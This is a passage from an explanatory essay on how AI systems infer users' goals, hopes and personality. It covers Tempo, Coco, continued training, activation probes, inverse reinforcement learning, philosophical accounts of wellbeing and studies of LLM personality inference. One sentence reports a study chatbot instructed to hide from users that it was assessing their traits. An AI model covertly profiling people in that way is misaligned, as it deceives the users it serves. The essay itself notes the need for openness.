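With the twelve answers, 87% of strivings got a positive rating for reflecting the person's priorities, compared with 73% without them. The hierarchy improved the set of strivings as a whole. Participants rated whether the set captured what mattered to them, and not only what they had happened to do. The version without a hierarchy averaged 0.07, the version with a hierarchy but without the twelve answers averaged 0.79, and the full system, which had both, averaged 0.57, so the answers did not help on this measure. They also led to some confident mistakes. One participant objected, "I am not pivoting to a career as a software engineer."

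All these ratings are participants' opinions of the descriptions, given after one week. Tempo recorded mostly work, and much of the participants' family life and health never appeared on screen. Some participants also behaved differently because they knew Tempo was recording them. One worked harder than usual and another blocked WhatsApp.

Participants made their edits in a single session at the end of the week, so the study couldn't show whether corrections lead to better inferences later. Relying on corrections is also difficult because users can't always supply them. One participant could tell that a striving was wrong but had nothing to put in its place: "I don't really know what the goal is myself". The engineer might well be in the same position. That participant sensibly suggested that the system offer a few alternatives to choose from.

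### Learning from reactions

Editing a hierarchy takes effort, but people react to a computer's suggestions all day. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes Coco, a desktop assistant that was trained on those reactions and offers help without being asked. Coco looks at recent screenshots and writes down what the user is doing, what they probably want, and whether it should step in. It periodically uses the GUM method to derive broader propositions from its stored notes, linking each proposition to the notes that support it.

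Coco counts its decision to offer help as correct if the user accepts the offer and as a mistake if they reject it. Training on these reactions alone might teach it to say nothing, because users can't reject help that it never offers. So Coco also searches its records for missed opportunities, when it kept quiet and the user then got stuck, repeated the same operation or asked an AI for help. The model then works out what it should have done in each case, and uses the corrected examples either to adjust its weights or to rewrite a list of rules in its instructions.

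One of the researchers saved the rules that Coco wrote during a week on the researcher's own computer. By the second day, Coco had learned that a visible "TODO" often meant that help was welcome. By the fifth, it offered help when the researcher was filling in a "TODO" but not when they were scrolling through the finished document. By the seventh, it had learned to help write missing text and to leave the researcher alone when they were adding content they had already checked.

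Ten other people used Coco for a week. Shao and colleagues rated it with an approximate F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both unwelcome interruptions and missed chances to help. For example, five welcome offers, five unwelcome ones and five occasions when the user had to ask would give a score of 0.5. The average score rose from 0.199 to 0.515 over the week. Nobody used a version that didn't learn, so part of the rise may have come from users finding out what Coco was good for. The score also leaves out times when someone wanted help but didn't ask.

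In a separate test with simulated users, one model scored 0.39 when the researchers gave it the exact description that defined each user. It scored 0.48 after learning from examples of when those users wanted help, and 0.19 with neither the description nor the examples. A record of reactions was therefore more useful than a correct written profile for deciding when to interrupt.

Coco learns from users' reactions when to speak. Shao and colleagues point out that nobody confirms the propositions in a GUM, but Coco relies on propositions of the same kind, and a user who accepts its help doesn't confirm them either. The engineer might welcome a draft letter from an assistant that was quite wrong about why she wanted it. A bigger problem for a mentor is that a user may reject a remark that is true. If a mentor told the engineer that her reasons for taking the post didn't fit with how she spent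 her evenings, and she closed the window in irritation, Coco's method would count the remark as a mistake and make similar ones less likely.

### Training on one person and choosing what to ask

The methods so far can keep everything a system learns about the user in written notes, although one version of Coco also changes the model's weights. Gwern wants to store far more about the person in the weights, by continuing to train a language model on everything they write. This technique is called dynamic evaluation. As the engineer writes new text, the model predicts each next word, or piece of a word, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the error. Mixing in a small amount of ordinary text helps the model keep its general abilities. The system also saves her emails, chats, commands and answers to questions in a log that it adds to but never rewrites, so that a newer model can learn from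 it later.

A model trained on a sentence may memorise it but fail to recall it when someone asks about the same thing in different words. Gwern also mentions evidence that models sometimes fail to learn negations, which could be serious if the engineer had written that she did *not* want to manage people. The proposed remedy is to have the model write paraphrases, questions and comparisons with related documents, and to train it on those too. This should make the knowledge easier to use, but if the model has misunderstood her, it will also be trained on its own mistakes.

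More records would not necessarily solve the problem. Gwern argues that daily life is highly predictable and "quickly uninformative about deeper properties", since people rarely do unusual things or examine their preferences in any depth. A mentor could watch the engineer for a thousand ordinary working days and learn to predict the next one very well, but still know little about how she would find running a department, which she has never done.

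Gwern would therefore have the system ask carefully chosen questions. Suppose it needs to find how many hours of meetings a week she could stand, and the answer is between 0 and 32. It could first ask whether she would accept 16, then 8 or 24 depending on her reply, and keep halving the range. Five questions would locate her limit to within an hour. If the numbers were chosen at random, it would take about sixty questions on average to do as well. Observing her current job might never reveal the limit, if she always has about six hours of meetings and puts up with them.

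Few of the things a mentor needs to know can be measured on a scale like this. For more open subjects, Gwern uses a prompt that has a language model read someone's writing, draft many questions, and write several possible answers to each before choosing the most interesting question. In Gwern's experience, this finds weak spots and questions whose answers are hard to predict. A system could also train several slightly different models of the engineer and compare their predictions of what she would say. There is little point in asking whether she would dislike longer hours if they all predict that she would, but it is worth asking whether she would miss design work if only half of them predict it.

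Gwern suspects that the differences in people's personalities and moral values could be captured in perhaps a few thousand bits, so the right questions might reveal a lot quickly. Nobody has tested the full method, and it only works if the answers contain real information about the user. The engineer can report fairly reliably how she feels about the meetings she has now, but her answer about running a department would be partly a guess, and training would put that guess into the model's weights as if it were a fact about her.

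### Reading the model's own picture of the user

A language model's replies can also depend on an unwritten guess about its user. As the model processes a message, it computes activations, temporary numbers that depend on its fixed weights and the text it is given. If the text suggests that the user is a teenager, some activations may represent this and affect the reply. This representation changes with each message and is not itself stored permanently, though the model can form it again from the same text.

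*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen et al., 2024) tests whether linear probes can read a language model's picture of its user. A linear probe predicts an attribute from a weighted sum of the model's activations. The researchers trained the probes on thousands of artificial conversations with users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. In Llama 2, an open model, the probes identified these attributes with 94% to 98% accuracy after a prompt that asked the model about the user. A second set of probes, for steering the model, reached 91% to 96%.

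A probe can be highly accurate even if the model has formed no belief about the user. Viegas (2024) gives the example of the message "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", from which a probe predicts that the user is wealthy. The model's activations might represent a rich person, or they might only represent the words "Rolls-Royce", which the probe has learned to associate with wealth.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested this doubt by measuring how well one could predict the same attributes from the wording of the conversations, without looking inside the model. Wording gave 98% accuracy for age, the same as the probe. For gender it gave 92% against the probe's 94%, for education 97% against 96%, and for socioeconomic status 96% against 97%. The steering probes were all less accurate than the wording. So the original accuracies can't show whether Llama 2 had a user model. To find out, researchers would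 need conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

Another approach is to change the supposed belief and see how the model's behaviour changes. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, trained decoders to extract a model's beliefs about its user from its activations. The decoders did better than asking the model directly, and they predicted how its behaviour would change when the researchers edited its internals. This is better evidence of a belief than a probe's accuracy, because a trace of the user's words would be less likely to predict the effect of the edit. Choi and colleagues worry, for instance, about a model that infers that someone is paranoid and then reinforces their fears.

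Researchers have also begun to look for the individual neurons involved in a model's guesses about its user. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a test in which a user mentions liking the gym and heavy weights, and the model has to fill in the user's gender in a Wikipedia-style fact box. The researchers then trace which neurons contributed to the answer. They call the set-up relatively contrived, and it forces the model to state a guess that it might never have used in an ordinary conversation.

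Much of this work concerns attributes such as age and gender, for which it is easy to make up examples with known answers. Training a probe for hopes would require many people whose real hopes somebody already knew. A probe trained on the hopes people state might only learn to recognise how people express them.

### What the user can read and correct

| Method | What the system keeps | What the user can read | How the user can correct it |
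|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT memory | Notes drawn from past chats | A summary | Edit the summary or give instructions |
| General user model | Propositions with confidence scores | The propositions | Edit, delete or add propositions |
| Tempo | A hierarchy from screen events to strivings | The hierarchy and the screenshots behind it | Reword, move, merge or remove items, with protection for edits |
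| Coco | Notes, propositions, and learned rules or weights | Potentially the notes, propositions and rules, but not the weights | Mainly by accepting or rejecting help |
| Continued training (Gwern) | A log and altered weights | The log | Add a correction and train on it |
| Activations | Nothing permanent | Nothing without special tools | Nothing without access to the model's internals |

The written methods are clearly easier to inspect and correct. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* describes how users can edit or delete the sources shown under a personalised reply. With continued training, the engineer could find a misleading email in the log, but she couldn't see what the model had learned from it. To remove the email's influence, she might have to train the model again from an earlier copy. Probes might one day let her inspect the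 model's activations, but they require access to the model's internals, which ordinary users of commercial chatbots don't have.

People who can check a model don't always do so. Several of Tempo's participants accepted strivings without looking at the evidence, because they found the system's output validating. In the test of the GUM, one participant wanted to hide propositions about their abilities even if they were true. A mentor could learn a great deal from the engineer's corrections, but some would reflect how she wants the mentor to see her.

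Even deleting a note may not change the advice. If she removed one saying that she wants to leave her firm, the language model could draw the same conclusion the next time she mentioned a job advert.

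## Why do records of behaviour leave a person's hopes and needs uncertain?

The engineer reads job adverts most evenings but never applies. This has at least three ordinary explanations. She may want to leave but fear rejection. She may just be curious about what other firms are doing. Or she may like her job but worry that her firm will make her redundant, and want to know what else is available.

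All three explanations predict the same browsing history, but they call for different advice. If she longs to leave, a mentor might help her send one application before she answers her employer. If she is only curious, it should ignore the adverts and discuss the management post on its merits. If she fears redundancy, it should ask whether the post would make her job any safer. This is called underdetermination, where several accounts of a person fit all the evidence equally well.

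### Why a longer record may not help

Under Bayes' rule, the probability of an explanation given the browsing history is proportional to its prior (how probable it was beforehand) multiplied by its likelihood (how probable it made that history). Suppose, for illustration, that a mentor starts with priors of 0.5 for longing, 0.3 for curiosity and 0.2 for worry. Each explanation gives a probability of 0.8 that she will read adverts on a given evening without applying.

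After one such evening, the products are 0.40, 0.24 and 0.16. Dividing each by their sum, 0.80, gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 again. A thousand such evenings would also leave these probabilities unchanged, because the same factor cancels every time. A second mentor that started with 0.2 for longing and 0.5 for worry would keep its starting probabilities after processing the same log, and would give different advice.

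Evidence helps when some explanations make it more likely than others do. Suppose she reads far more adverts than usual on the evening after her firm loses a contract. If this had a probability of 0.6 under worry and 0.2 under each of the other explanations, the first mentor's probability for worry would rise from 0.2 to 0.43 and its probability for longing would fall to 0.36, so it would learn more from this one observation than it did from the thousand evenings.

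In reality the likelihoods are never exactly equal, and a long record can magnify a small difference between them. But the mentor has to guess the likelihoods, and a long record also magnifies the mistakes in its guesses.

### One behaviour, many rewards

Computer scientists study a general version of this problem called inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring what someone wants from what they do. They represent wants as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, even when the person acts perfectly rationally. One of them is always a reward of zero for everything, because someone who wants nothing can't choose wrongly (*Learning from humans*, The Gradient). Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward function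 that makes the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. This rule excludes the zero reward but provides no further evidence about the person.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward changes none of a person's decisions, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. An observer can remove other ambiguities by watching a rational person in enough different environments. The worst ambiguity arises when the person may not be rational, and watching them in more environments may not remove it.

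### The planner-reward argument

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour, including the person's biases and mistakes. The person's policy is what they would do in every possible situation. A planner and a reward function fit the person if together they produce that policy. To make the problem as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows the whole policy, and so can predict the person perfectly, but still has to work out the reward function.

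In one situation from the engineer's evenings, she has an advert open and can either read it or apply. She reads it. Three planners with different rewards explain this equally well:

| Planner | Reward for reading | Reward for applying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | She reads |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | She reads |
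| Indifferent: reads whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | She reads |

Even perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour is compatible with their wanting something, wanting the opposite or wanting nothing. Suppose a reward function gives 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else. A rational planner, which maximises reward, would then behave exactly as the person does. An anti-rational planner, which minimises reward, would do the same if the signs were reversed. An indifferent planner, which produces the person's behaviour whatever the rewards are, fits any reward function.

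The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward. Their argument then runs as follows:

1. From any planner and reward that fit, a program can compute the policy with one short extra instruction, which applies the planner to the reward. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
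2. From the policy, a program can build each of the three pairs in the table with a few short instructions. So none of them is much more complex than the policy.
3. The three pairs are therefore about as simple as any explanation that fits.
4. A realistic explanation must also specify which biases the person has and how strong they are. This takes extra information, so the realistic explanation is probably more complex than the three in the table.
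5. Reversing the signs of both the realistic planner and its reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program. So simplicity can't distinguish what the person wants from its exact opposite.

The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, in which those short instructions are in fact short. Someone could design a language that represents the right explanation by a single character, but they would have to know the right explanation first. Step 4 is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by citing an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a realistic planner would have to include many details of this kind. Even if step 4 is wrong, step 5 still shows that simplicity alone does not identify a person's wants.

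Caution wouldn't protect an adviser that knew nothing about the planner, either. Whatever the adviser did, for some possible reward function the loss would be at least half the largest possible loss.

The engineer's behaviour doesn't rule out that she always does what she least wants to do. People reject this explanation because they already assume that others mostly try to get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions, and they include views about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about what others want, so they must share some of these assumptions. A mentor needs them too, and the practical question is how much they can help it infer about its user's hopes and needs.

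### Assumptions about mistakes

The most common assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they tend to choose the better option but sometimes make random mistakes, with worse mistakes being rarer. In the usual formula, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βv), where v is the action's value and β is how reliably the person chooses well.

If β is 1 and the engineer values applying one point more than only reading, the formula predicts that she will apply on 73% of evenings. If she values reading one point more, it predicts 27%. Each evening without an application therefore multiplies the odds that she prefers reading by about 2.7, or about 22,000 over ten evenings. The system would then be almost certain that she doesn't want to apply. If fear is what stops her every evening, the system is wrong, because the formula treats her lapses as random slips that average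 out over time, while fear pushes her the same way each evening.

A better model could include the fear. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes improving such models by adding known biases by hand or by learning the link between wants and actions from data. Both should help with errors that most people share. But a model that allows for fear can explain almost any failure to act as a wish blocked by fear. For example, the engineer has also never applied to join the navy, and the mentor should not conclude from this that she wants to.

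The assumed link between wants and actions may also have to be extremely accurate. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, compared inferred rewards with true ones on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all possible policies in the same order. Any error, however small, in the system's figure for the discount rate (how much less someone cares about a reward because it comes later) can put the inferred reward 0.5 or more from the true one, which makes the two almost unrelated. The same holds if the system is slightly wrong about the consequences of the person's actions. An error in β does not have this effect.

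An invented example shows how a small error can matter so much. Suppose one account of the engineer's wants gives her 99,000 points for becoming a manager and takes away 100,000 a year later. If she values next year's points at 0.99 of this year's, the gain and loss cancel and don't affect what she does, so a system that assumes 0.99 can't rule this account out. If the true figure is 0.98, the loss counts for only 98,000. By this account, becoming a manager would then leave her 1,000 points better off, which could outweigh everything else she cares about.

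Real people are unlikely to have wants like these. Skalse and Abate suggest that excluding strange reward functions might avoid the problem, as long as the true one isn't excluded too. Their theorems also concern the worst case, and a system may do much better with ordinary people. Even so, a system can't assume that a nearly correct theory of human behaviour will give it a nearly correct account of what someone wants. The remedies Skalse and Abate suggest include combining behaviour with other sources of data and checking the inferred rewards carefully.

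### Conversation and prior knowledge

The mentor can also learn from what the engineer tells it. If she wrote, "I keep looking, but I'd never dare apply", longing would become a much more likely explanation than curiosity. The planner-reward argument still applies, because everything she would say is also part of her policy, and an anti-rational speaker would misreport every wish. But if the mentor assumes that people usually mean what they say about themselves, it can rule out many explanations that fit her browsing but not her words.

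The assumption is reasonable but weakest when she most needs advice. She may not know why she reads the adverts. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that even the order of the questions changes how people judge their own values.

A mentor built on a language model also has prior knowledge from an enormous number of descriptions of people hoping, procrastinating and changing their minds, so it would give hardly any weight to the theory that the engineer wants the opposite of whatever she does. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, which shows only that the necessary assumptions can't come from observing her behaviour alone. They could plausibly come from what other people have written.

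This knowledge seems good enough to dismiss absurd explanations, but the engineer's three explanations are all normal. The model's training text can supply only the starting odds for each, such as how often people who read job adverts without applying turn out to want to leave their jobs. If her behaviour fits each explanation equally well, it doesn't change those odds. The mentor's description of her might then be fluent and sympathetic but really describe the average person who reads job adverts.

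The average also depends on who is judging. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A model trained mostly on one culture's writing could learn that culture's explanations and apply them to everyone.

### When people do more than they want to

All three explanations assume that the engineer reads as many adverts as she wants to, but she may read more than she wants to. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might reasonably refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping the host will take it away.

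They model this conflict by dividing a person into an impulsive "system 1" and a thoughtful "system 2". The person works through a series of items, such as videos or, in this case, job adverts. After each item, impulse carries her on to the next with probability p, whether or not she has had enough. With probability q she is still interested and gets something out of the next item. While her interest lasts, each item is worth v on average, and every item costs her W, the value of what she could otherwise be doing. If she visits the site at all, the averages for one session are:

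- **items read** = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- **net value to her** = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first part covers the items she wants and the second covers those she reads after she has had enough.

Let v be 3 and W be 1. If q is 0.9 and p is 0, she reads ten adverts in an average session and gains 20. If q is 0.75 and p is 6/7, her average session is the same length, but she wanted only four of the ten adverts and gains 2.

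If q stays at 0.75 but the site makes the adverts harder to resist, p rises. When p reaches 8/9, she reads twelve and gains nothing overall. If p rises further, she can see that a visit would do her more harm than good, so she stops visiting. Her use of the site therefore peaks when she gains nothing from it. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this could explain why some of the heaviest users of social media suddenly delete their accounts.

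The platform in this model is designed only to make the user happy, so the mistake doesn't come from greed. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a browser plug-in working for the user would make the same mistake if it had only the user's activity to go on. A mentor that relied on the engineer's browsing history would have this problem too, as does Microsoft's Copilot Journeys when it relies on time spent on a site.

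Other data can help to tell the two cases apart. The mentor could ask the engineer how many adverts she had meant to read, or whether she feels better after long sessions than after short ones. It could also suggest a break, since someone who is still interested will probably carry on afterwards, while someone acting on impulse is more likely to stop. Even a few answers could help the mentor interpret a much larger log.

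Kleinberg and colleagues did not fit this theoretical model to data from real users. They also make the normative assumption that the thoughtful system's preferences are the person's actual ones. That is plausible for potato chips but less obvious for the engineer. She may have decided on reflection that she ought to be content with her job, and her impulse to look at adverts may be a better guide to what she hopes for.

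### What would make the user model right?

It is hard to find out what the engineer wants, and also hard to decide what would make a user model of her accurate. The simplest standard, matching what she wants now, would suit a digital twin but not a mentor, because people can want things that turn out badly. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail.

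Many philosophers have therefore connected a person's good with informed desires, meaning what the person would want if they understood their options. An influential version comes from a 1986 essay by Peter Railton, reprinted in Railton (2003), *Facts, Values, and Norms*. Railton imagines giving someone complete and vivid knowledge of themselves and their circumstances, and perfect reasoning about how to achieve their aims. The person's good then depends on what this idealised version of them would want the ordinary person to want, in the ordinary person's situation.

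In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows this, would want him to want clear liquids. Clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and circumstances, which Lonnie-Plus's advice reflects but doesn't create.

By this standard, the engineer's agreement or disagreement today would not settle whether a claim in the user model about what is good for her is accurate. To check the claim, the mentor would need facts about the firm, the work and how she reacts to both. It would still have a reason to take her opinion seriously. Railton expects people to be better judges of their own interests than outsiders usually are, because experience tends to bring their wants closer to their interests. Lonnie, for example, eventually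 tries a soft drink, feels better and, over several trips, comes to want clear liquids whenever he feels unwell in this way. But the process is unreliable, and some people never discover some of their most basic interests.

### Objections to the ideal adviser

The ideal adviser may be impossible. *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel, 1994) calls the approach unworkable, partly because nobody could know what all their possible lives would be like. In one of Sobel's examples, an adviser who has already experienced many kisses can no longer experience a first kiss. If the adviser instead forgot each life before trying the next, its judgements at different times might conflict. Gwern's summary, *Against utilitarianism*, replies that Sobel demands an infallible judge, and that a judge who sometimes makes mistakes could still be useful.

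Connie Rosati raised two more objections in 1995, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review. First, the adviser may care about different things from the person. For example, a person without empathy might freely point out her friends' faults. Her adviser would need empathy to understand how this hurts them, but she may not care what an empathetic adviser wants for her. Second, some lives require different personalities to appreciate. An adviser who could fully appreciate both a sympathetic life and a resolutely insensitive one might have no stable character on which to base a preference for either.

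Norlin answers that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that it is impossible. A more modest account might also avoid the problem by asking what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing. This seems the better standard for a mentor. The engineer could shadow a manager for a week and see whether she still wanted the post, but no one can show her everything about both careers. However, the answer may depend on what she learns. If some well-informed versions of her preferred management and others preferred design, perhaps neither life would be better for her, and an accurate user model would have to record a tie.

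David Enoch asks why informed desires should have any special authority. Cleaning a watch can make it more accurate because the time doesn't depend on the watch. But if something is good for a person only because she desires it, there seems to be no independent fact that better information would help her desires to track. Sobel replied in 2009 that she learns from the information what the option is really like. If the engineer wants the post because she imagines a year of designing products with a bigger budget, her desire isn't really for the post as it is. Sobel accepted that informed-desire accounts faced serious objections, but considered these accounts the most plausible available.

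### Needs

Another approach is to judge the user model by the person's needs. Railton's examples of needs include the food that keeps people healthy and the activities and relationships that keep them sane. Political philosophers have proposed more general standards. John Rawls's includes rights, opportunities and income, while Amartya Sen's concerns what people are actually able to do and be.

A mentor could check some of its user model's claims about the engineer's needs without settling what she hopes for. For example, it could find out whether she sleeps enough and has colleagues she can talk to, and whether she does worse when she lacks either.

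But a standard list of needs leaves out much of what distinguishes one good life from another. Scanlon points out in his Tanner lecture on well-being that two lives could be equal by Rawls's or Sen's criteria even though one was much happier and more successful for the person living it. These criteria are meant to cover only what social institutions are responsible for providing. The engineer could have enough rest, money and company in either job, so even if the user model were right about all of these needs, the mentor might have no reason to recommend one job over the other.

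### Experiences that can't be judged in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that some choices lead to experiences so new that people can't judge them beforehand. Paul calls these transformative experiences. Becoming a parent is a standard example, because someone without children can't fully know what it would be like, and having a child may also change what they care about. Such experiences are a problem for the usual method of choosing whatever best satisfies one's present preferences.

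Becoming a manager is usually a smaller change, but it can have some of the same features. Railton describes a worker who moves from the shop floor into management and becomes less responsive to employees' grievances than he had once wanted managers to be. The engineer might likewise come to value running a department in a way she can't now imagine. She could then give different answers before and after the change, even if each time she was honest and knew the facts then available to her.

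If she took the post and came to love it, this wouldn't show that she had hoped to lead people all along. The experience might have created the hope, and a mentor that persuaded her to accept would have helped create it. An accurate user model would separate what she wants now from what she would probably want after two years in the post. It might also have to record that she doesn't yet have a settled hope about leading people. In that case, any settled hope the mentor attributed to her would be wrong, and more records of her past browsing couldn't correct the mistake.

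## How accurately can temperament be inferred, and against what is accuracy measured?

The engineer's temperament should be the easiest to check of the things a mentor would need to infer about her. A tendency to worry would show in many situations over many years, and psychologists have long measured such tendencies. Her hopes are harder to check because they may be recent and she may never have mentioned them to anyone. A mentor that can't infer temperament accurately is unlikely to do better with hopes and needs.

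### Trait scores and correlations

Most of the research uses the "Big Five" traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, which is roughly how readily someone feels anxious or upset. People rate how well each statement in a questionnaire describes them. One very short questionnaire, the BFI-10, has two statements for each trait. If the engineer gave herself 4 out of 5 for "gets nervous easily" and 2 for "is relaxed, handles stress well", the second answer would be reversed to a 4, and her neuroticism score would be 4. Longer questionnaires have ten or more statements per trait, so one careless answer matters less.

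To test an AI system, researchers have it infer scores for many people and calculate the correlation, r, between those scores and the questionnaire's. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means one doesn't help predict the other. Correlation ignores constant errors, so a system that rated everyone one point too nervous could still have a correlation of 1.

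A correlation describes how well inferred scores match measured ones across a group, but a mentor advises one person. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve and their correlation is r, the chance that an inference puts someone on the correct side of the median is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. For r = 0.5, this is two-thirds, compared with one-half for a coin toss.

Suppose a system with a correlation of 0.5 infers that the engineer is more neurotic than 84% of people. The best estimate of her questionnaire score is only the 69th percentile, and her actual score has roughly a one-in-three chance of falling outside the range from the 36th to the 91st. More extreme inferences are more reliable indicators of which side of the median she is on. If the system placed her above 98% of people, she would have about an 88% chance of scoring above the median.

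With the invented numbers for the management post, an inference was worth following only if it was right more than 60% of the time. For a trait split at the median, 60% accuracy requires a correlation of about 0.31 between the inferred trait and the actual one.

### From Facebook likes to chatbots

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel showed in 2013 that a computer could infer personality traits from what people liked on Facebook. They reduced the likes of more than 58,000 volunteers to a smaller set of numbers and used these to predict questionnaire scores. Predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.43 for openness and at 0.29 to 0.40 for the other four traits.

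In 2015 Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell compared a computer's predictions of personality from Facebook likes with the judgements of people's friends. The computer's predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with self-report, against 0.49 for a friend's judgements. The computer needed about ten likes to do better than a typical work colleague and about 300 to match a spouse. This study is the source of the often repeated finding that likes predict personality better than most of a person's social connections do. *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* (2023) also cites the finding. The comparison somewhat favoured the computer, because researchers had trained it to predict self-report questionnaire scores, while the friends had no such training and gave their ratings on a much shorter form.

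Those systems needed thousands of people with known scores to learn from, but language models can attempt the task without any. Peters and Matz (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, gave people's Facebook posts to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found an average correlation of 0.29 between the trait scores the models inferred and the ones people reported for themselves.

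A mentor would learn about its user mostly from conversation. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, Cerf and Matz, 2024) tested this kind of inference with 566 people, who each exchanged 15 messages with a GPT-4 chatbot and then filled in a 60-item personality questionnaire. GPT-4 scored each person's traits from the transcript three times, and the researchers compared the averaged scores with the questionnaire results. The average correlation was 0.44 when the chatbot had been told to find out about the user's traits, 0.22 when it had been told only to get to know the user, and 0.12 when it had been told simply to be a helpful assistant.

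| Evidence | Study | Average correlation with self-report | Chance of the right side of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat with an ordinary assistant | Peters and colleagues | 0.12 | 54% |
| Getting-acquainted chat | Peters and colleagues | 0.22 | 57% |
| Facebook posts | Peters and Matz | 0.29 | 59% |
| Chat that probes for traits | Peters and colleagues | 0.44 | 65% |
| A friend's rating | Youyou and colleagues | 0.49 | 66% |
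| Facebook likes, with training | Youyou and colleagues | 0.56 | 69% |

So a mentor that only answered the engineer's questions might learn very little about her temperament from 15 messages, while one that asked about her could learn a moderate amount. People rated the probing chat about as pleasant and natural as the getting-acquainted one. But the chatbot had instructions to hide that it was assessing them. A mentor should presumably be open about this, and people might then answer more guardedly.

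### Results from 2025 and 2026

The newer results conflict. The most encouraging come from Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*. They had seven language models score personality from people's spoken streams of thought or daily video diaries. The scores agreed with self-report at least as well as other people's ratings usually do, and the average across models agreed best. The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell* reports that the study included more than 160 people. It suggests that AI may understand people better than their close family and friends do, but also says that the study did not directly compare the two.

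*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) reports much worse results from 518 interviews about people's recent experiences. The best of the three models tested reached a correlation of 0.25 for conscientiousness, and no model exceeded 0.15 for any other trait. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 mini did no better on the same interviews. Its highest correlation was 0.16, and its correlation for extraversion was slightly negative. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues suggest that people may reveal more when they talk freely than when they answer an interviewer's questions. GPT-5 mini is also a small model from August 2025, so a stronger current model might do better.

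Training helped a great deal with some traits. After the researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini on 80% of the interviews, its correlations on the remainder reached 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness, but were still slightly negative for openness. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* reports the same general pattern, with the weakest results from models that had no training for the task.

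The two high figures may overstate how well the trained model could distinguish between individuals. The interviews came from five groups, including firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis and first-year students, and the questions differed between groups. A model could learn to identify firefighters' interviews and predict the average firefighter score for each one. If the groups' averages differed, this would raise the correlation without distinguishing one firefighter from another, and a test on interviews from the same five groups wouldn't reveal the problem.

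*Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to a mentor's first meeting with a user. Each participant had 20 short conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, on questions such as how they had handled a recent mistake, and then filled in a 50-item questionnaire. Correlations between the traits inferred from the conversations and the questionnaire scores ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion. These figures are very uncertain because the study had only 33 participants. The true correlation for agreeableness could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64.

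Matšenas and colleagues also call the two methods statistically equivalent for three traits, because the average scores did not differ significantly. Similar averages are weak evidence of accuracy, because the averages would be identical even if the chat rated half the participants ten points too high and the other half ten points too low.

### Browsing history

Two studies are more relevant to the engineer's evening browsing. *Visited Websites May Reveal Users' Demographic Information and Personality* (Lien, Bai and Chen, 2019) used browsing logs, collected through a Chrome plug-in, from 513 people who also took a personality test. The researchers sorted more than four million web addresses into 92 categories, such as email and shopping, and added the hours when each person was usually online. From the engineer's log, this method would use how much of her browsing fell into each category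 and that she was active in the evenings, but not which jobs she looked at.

The predictions typically missed by between 5 and 6 points on a 50-point scale. Always guessing the average would also give small errors, because most people score near the middle of such scales. Lien and colleagues acknowledge that their basic models may have done little more than guess the average. With one of the methods, first sorting people into clusters of similar users reduced the error for neuroticism from about 5.9 to 5.5 points. If 5.9 is roughly the error from guessing the average, the improvement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.36 between predicted and actual scores.

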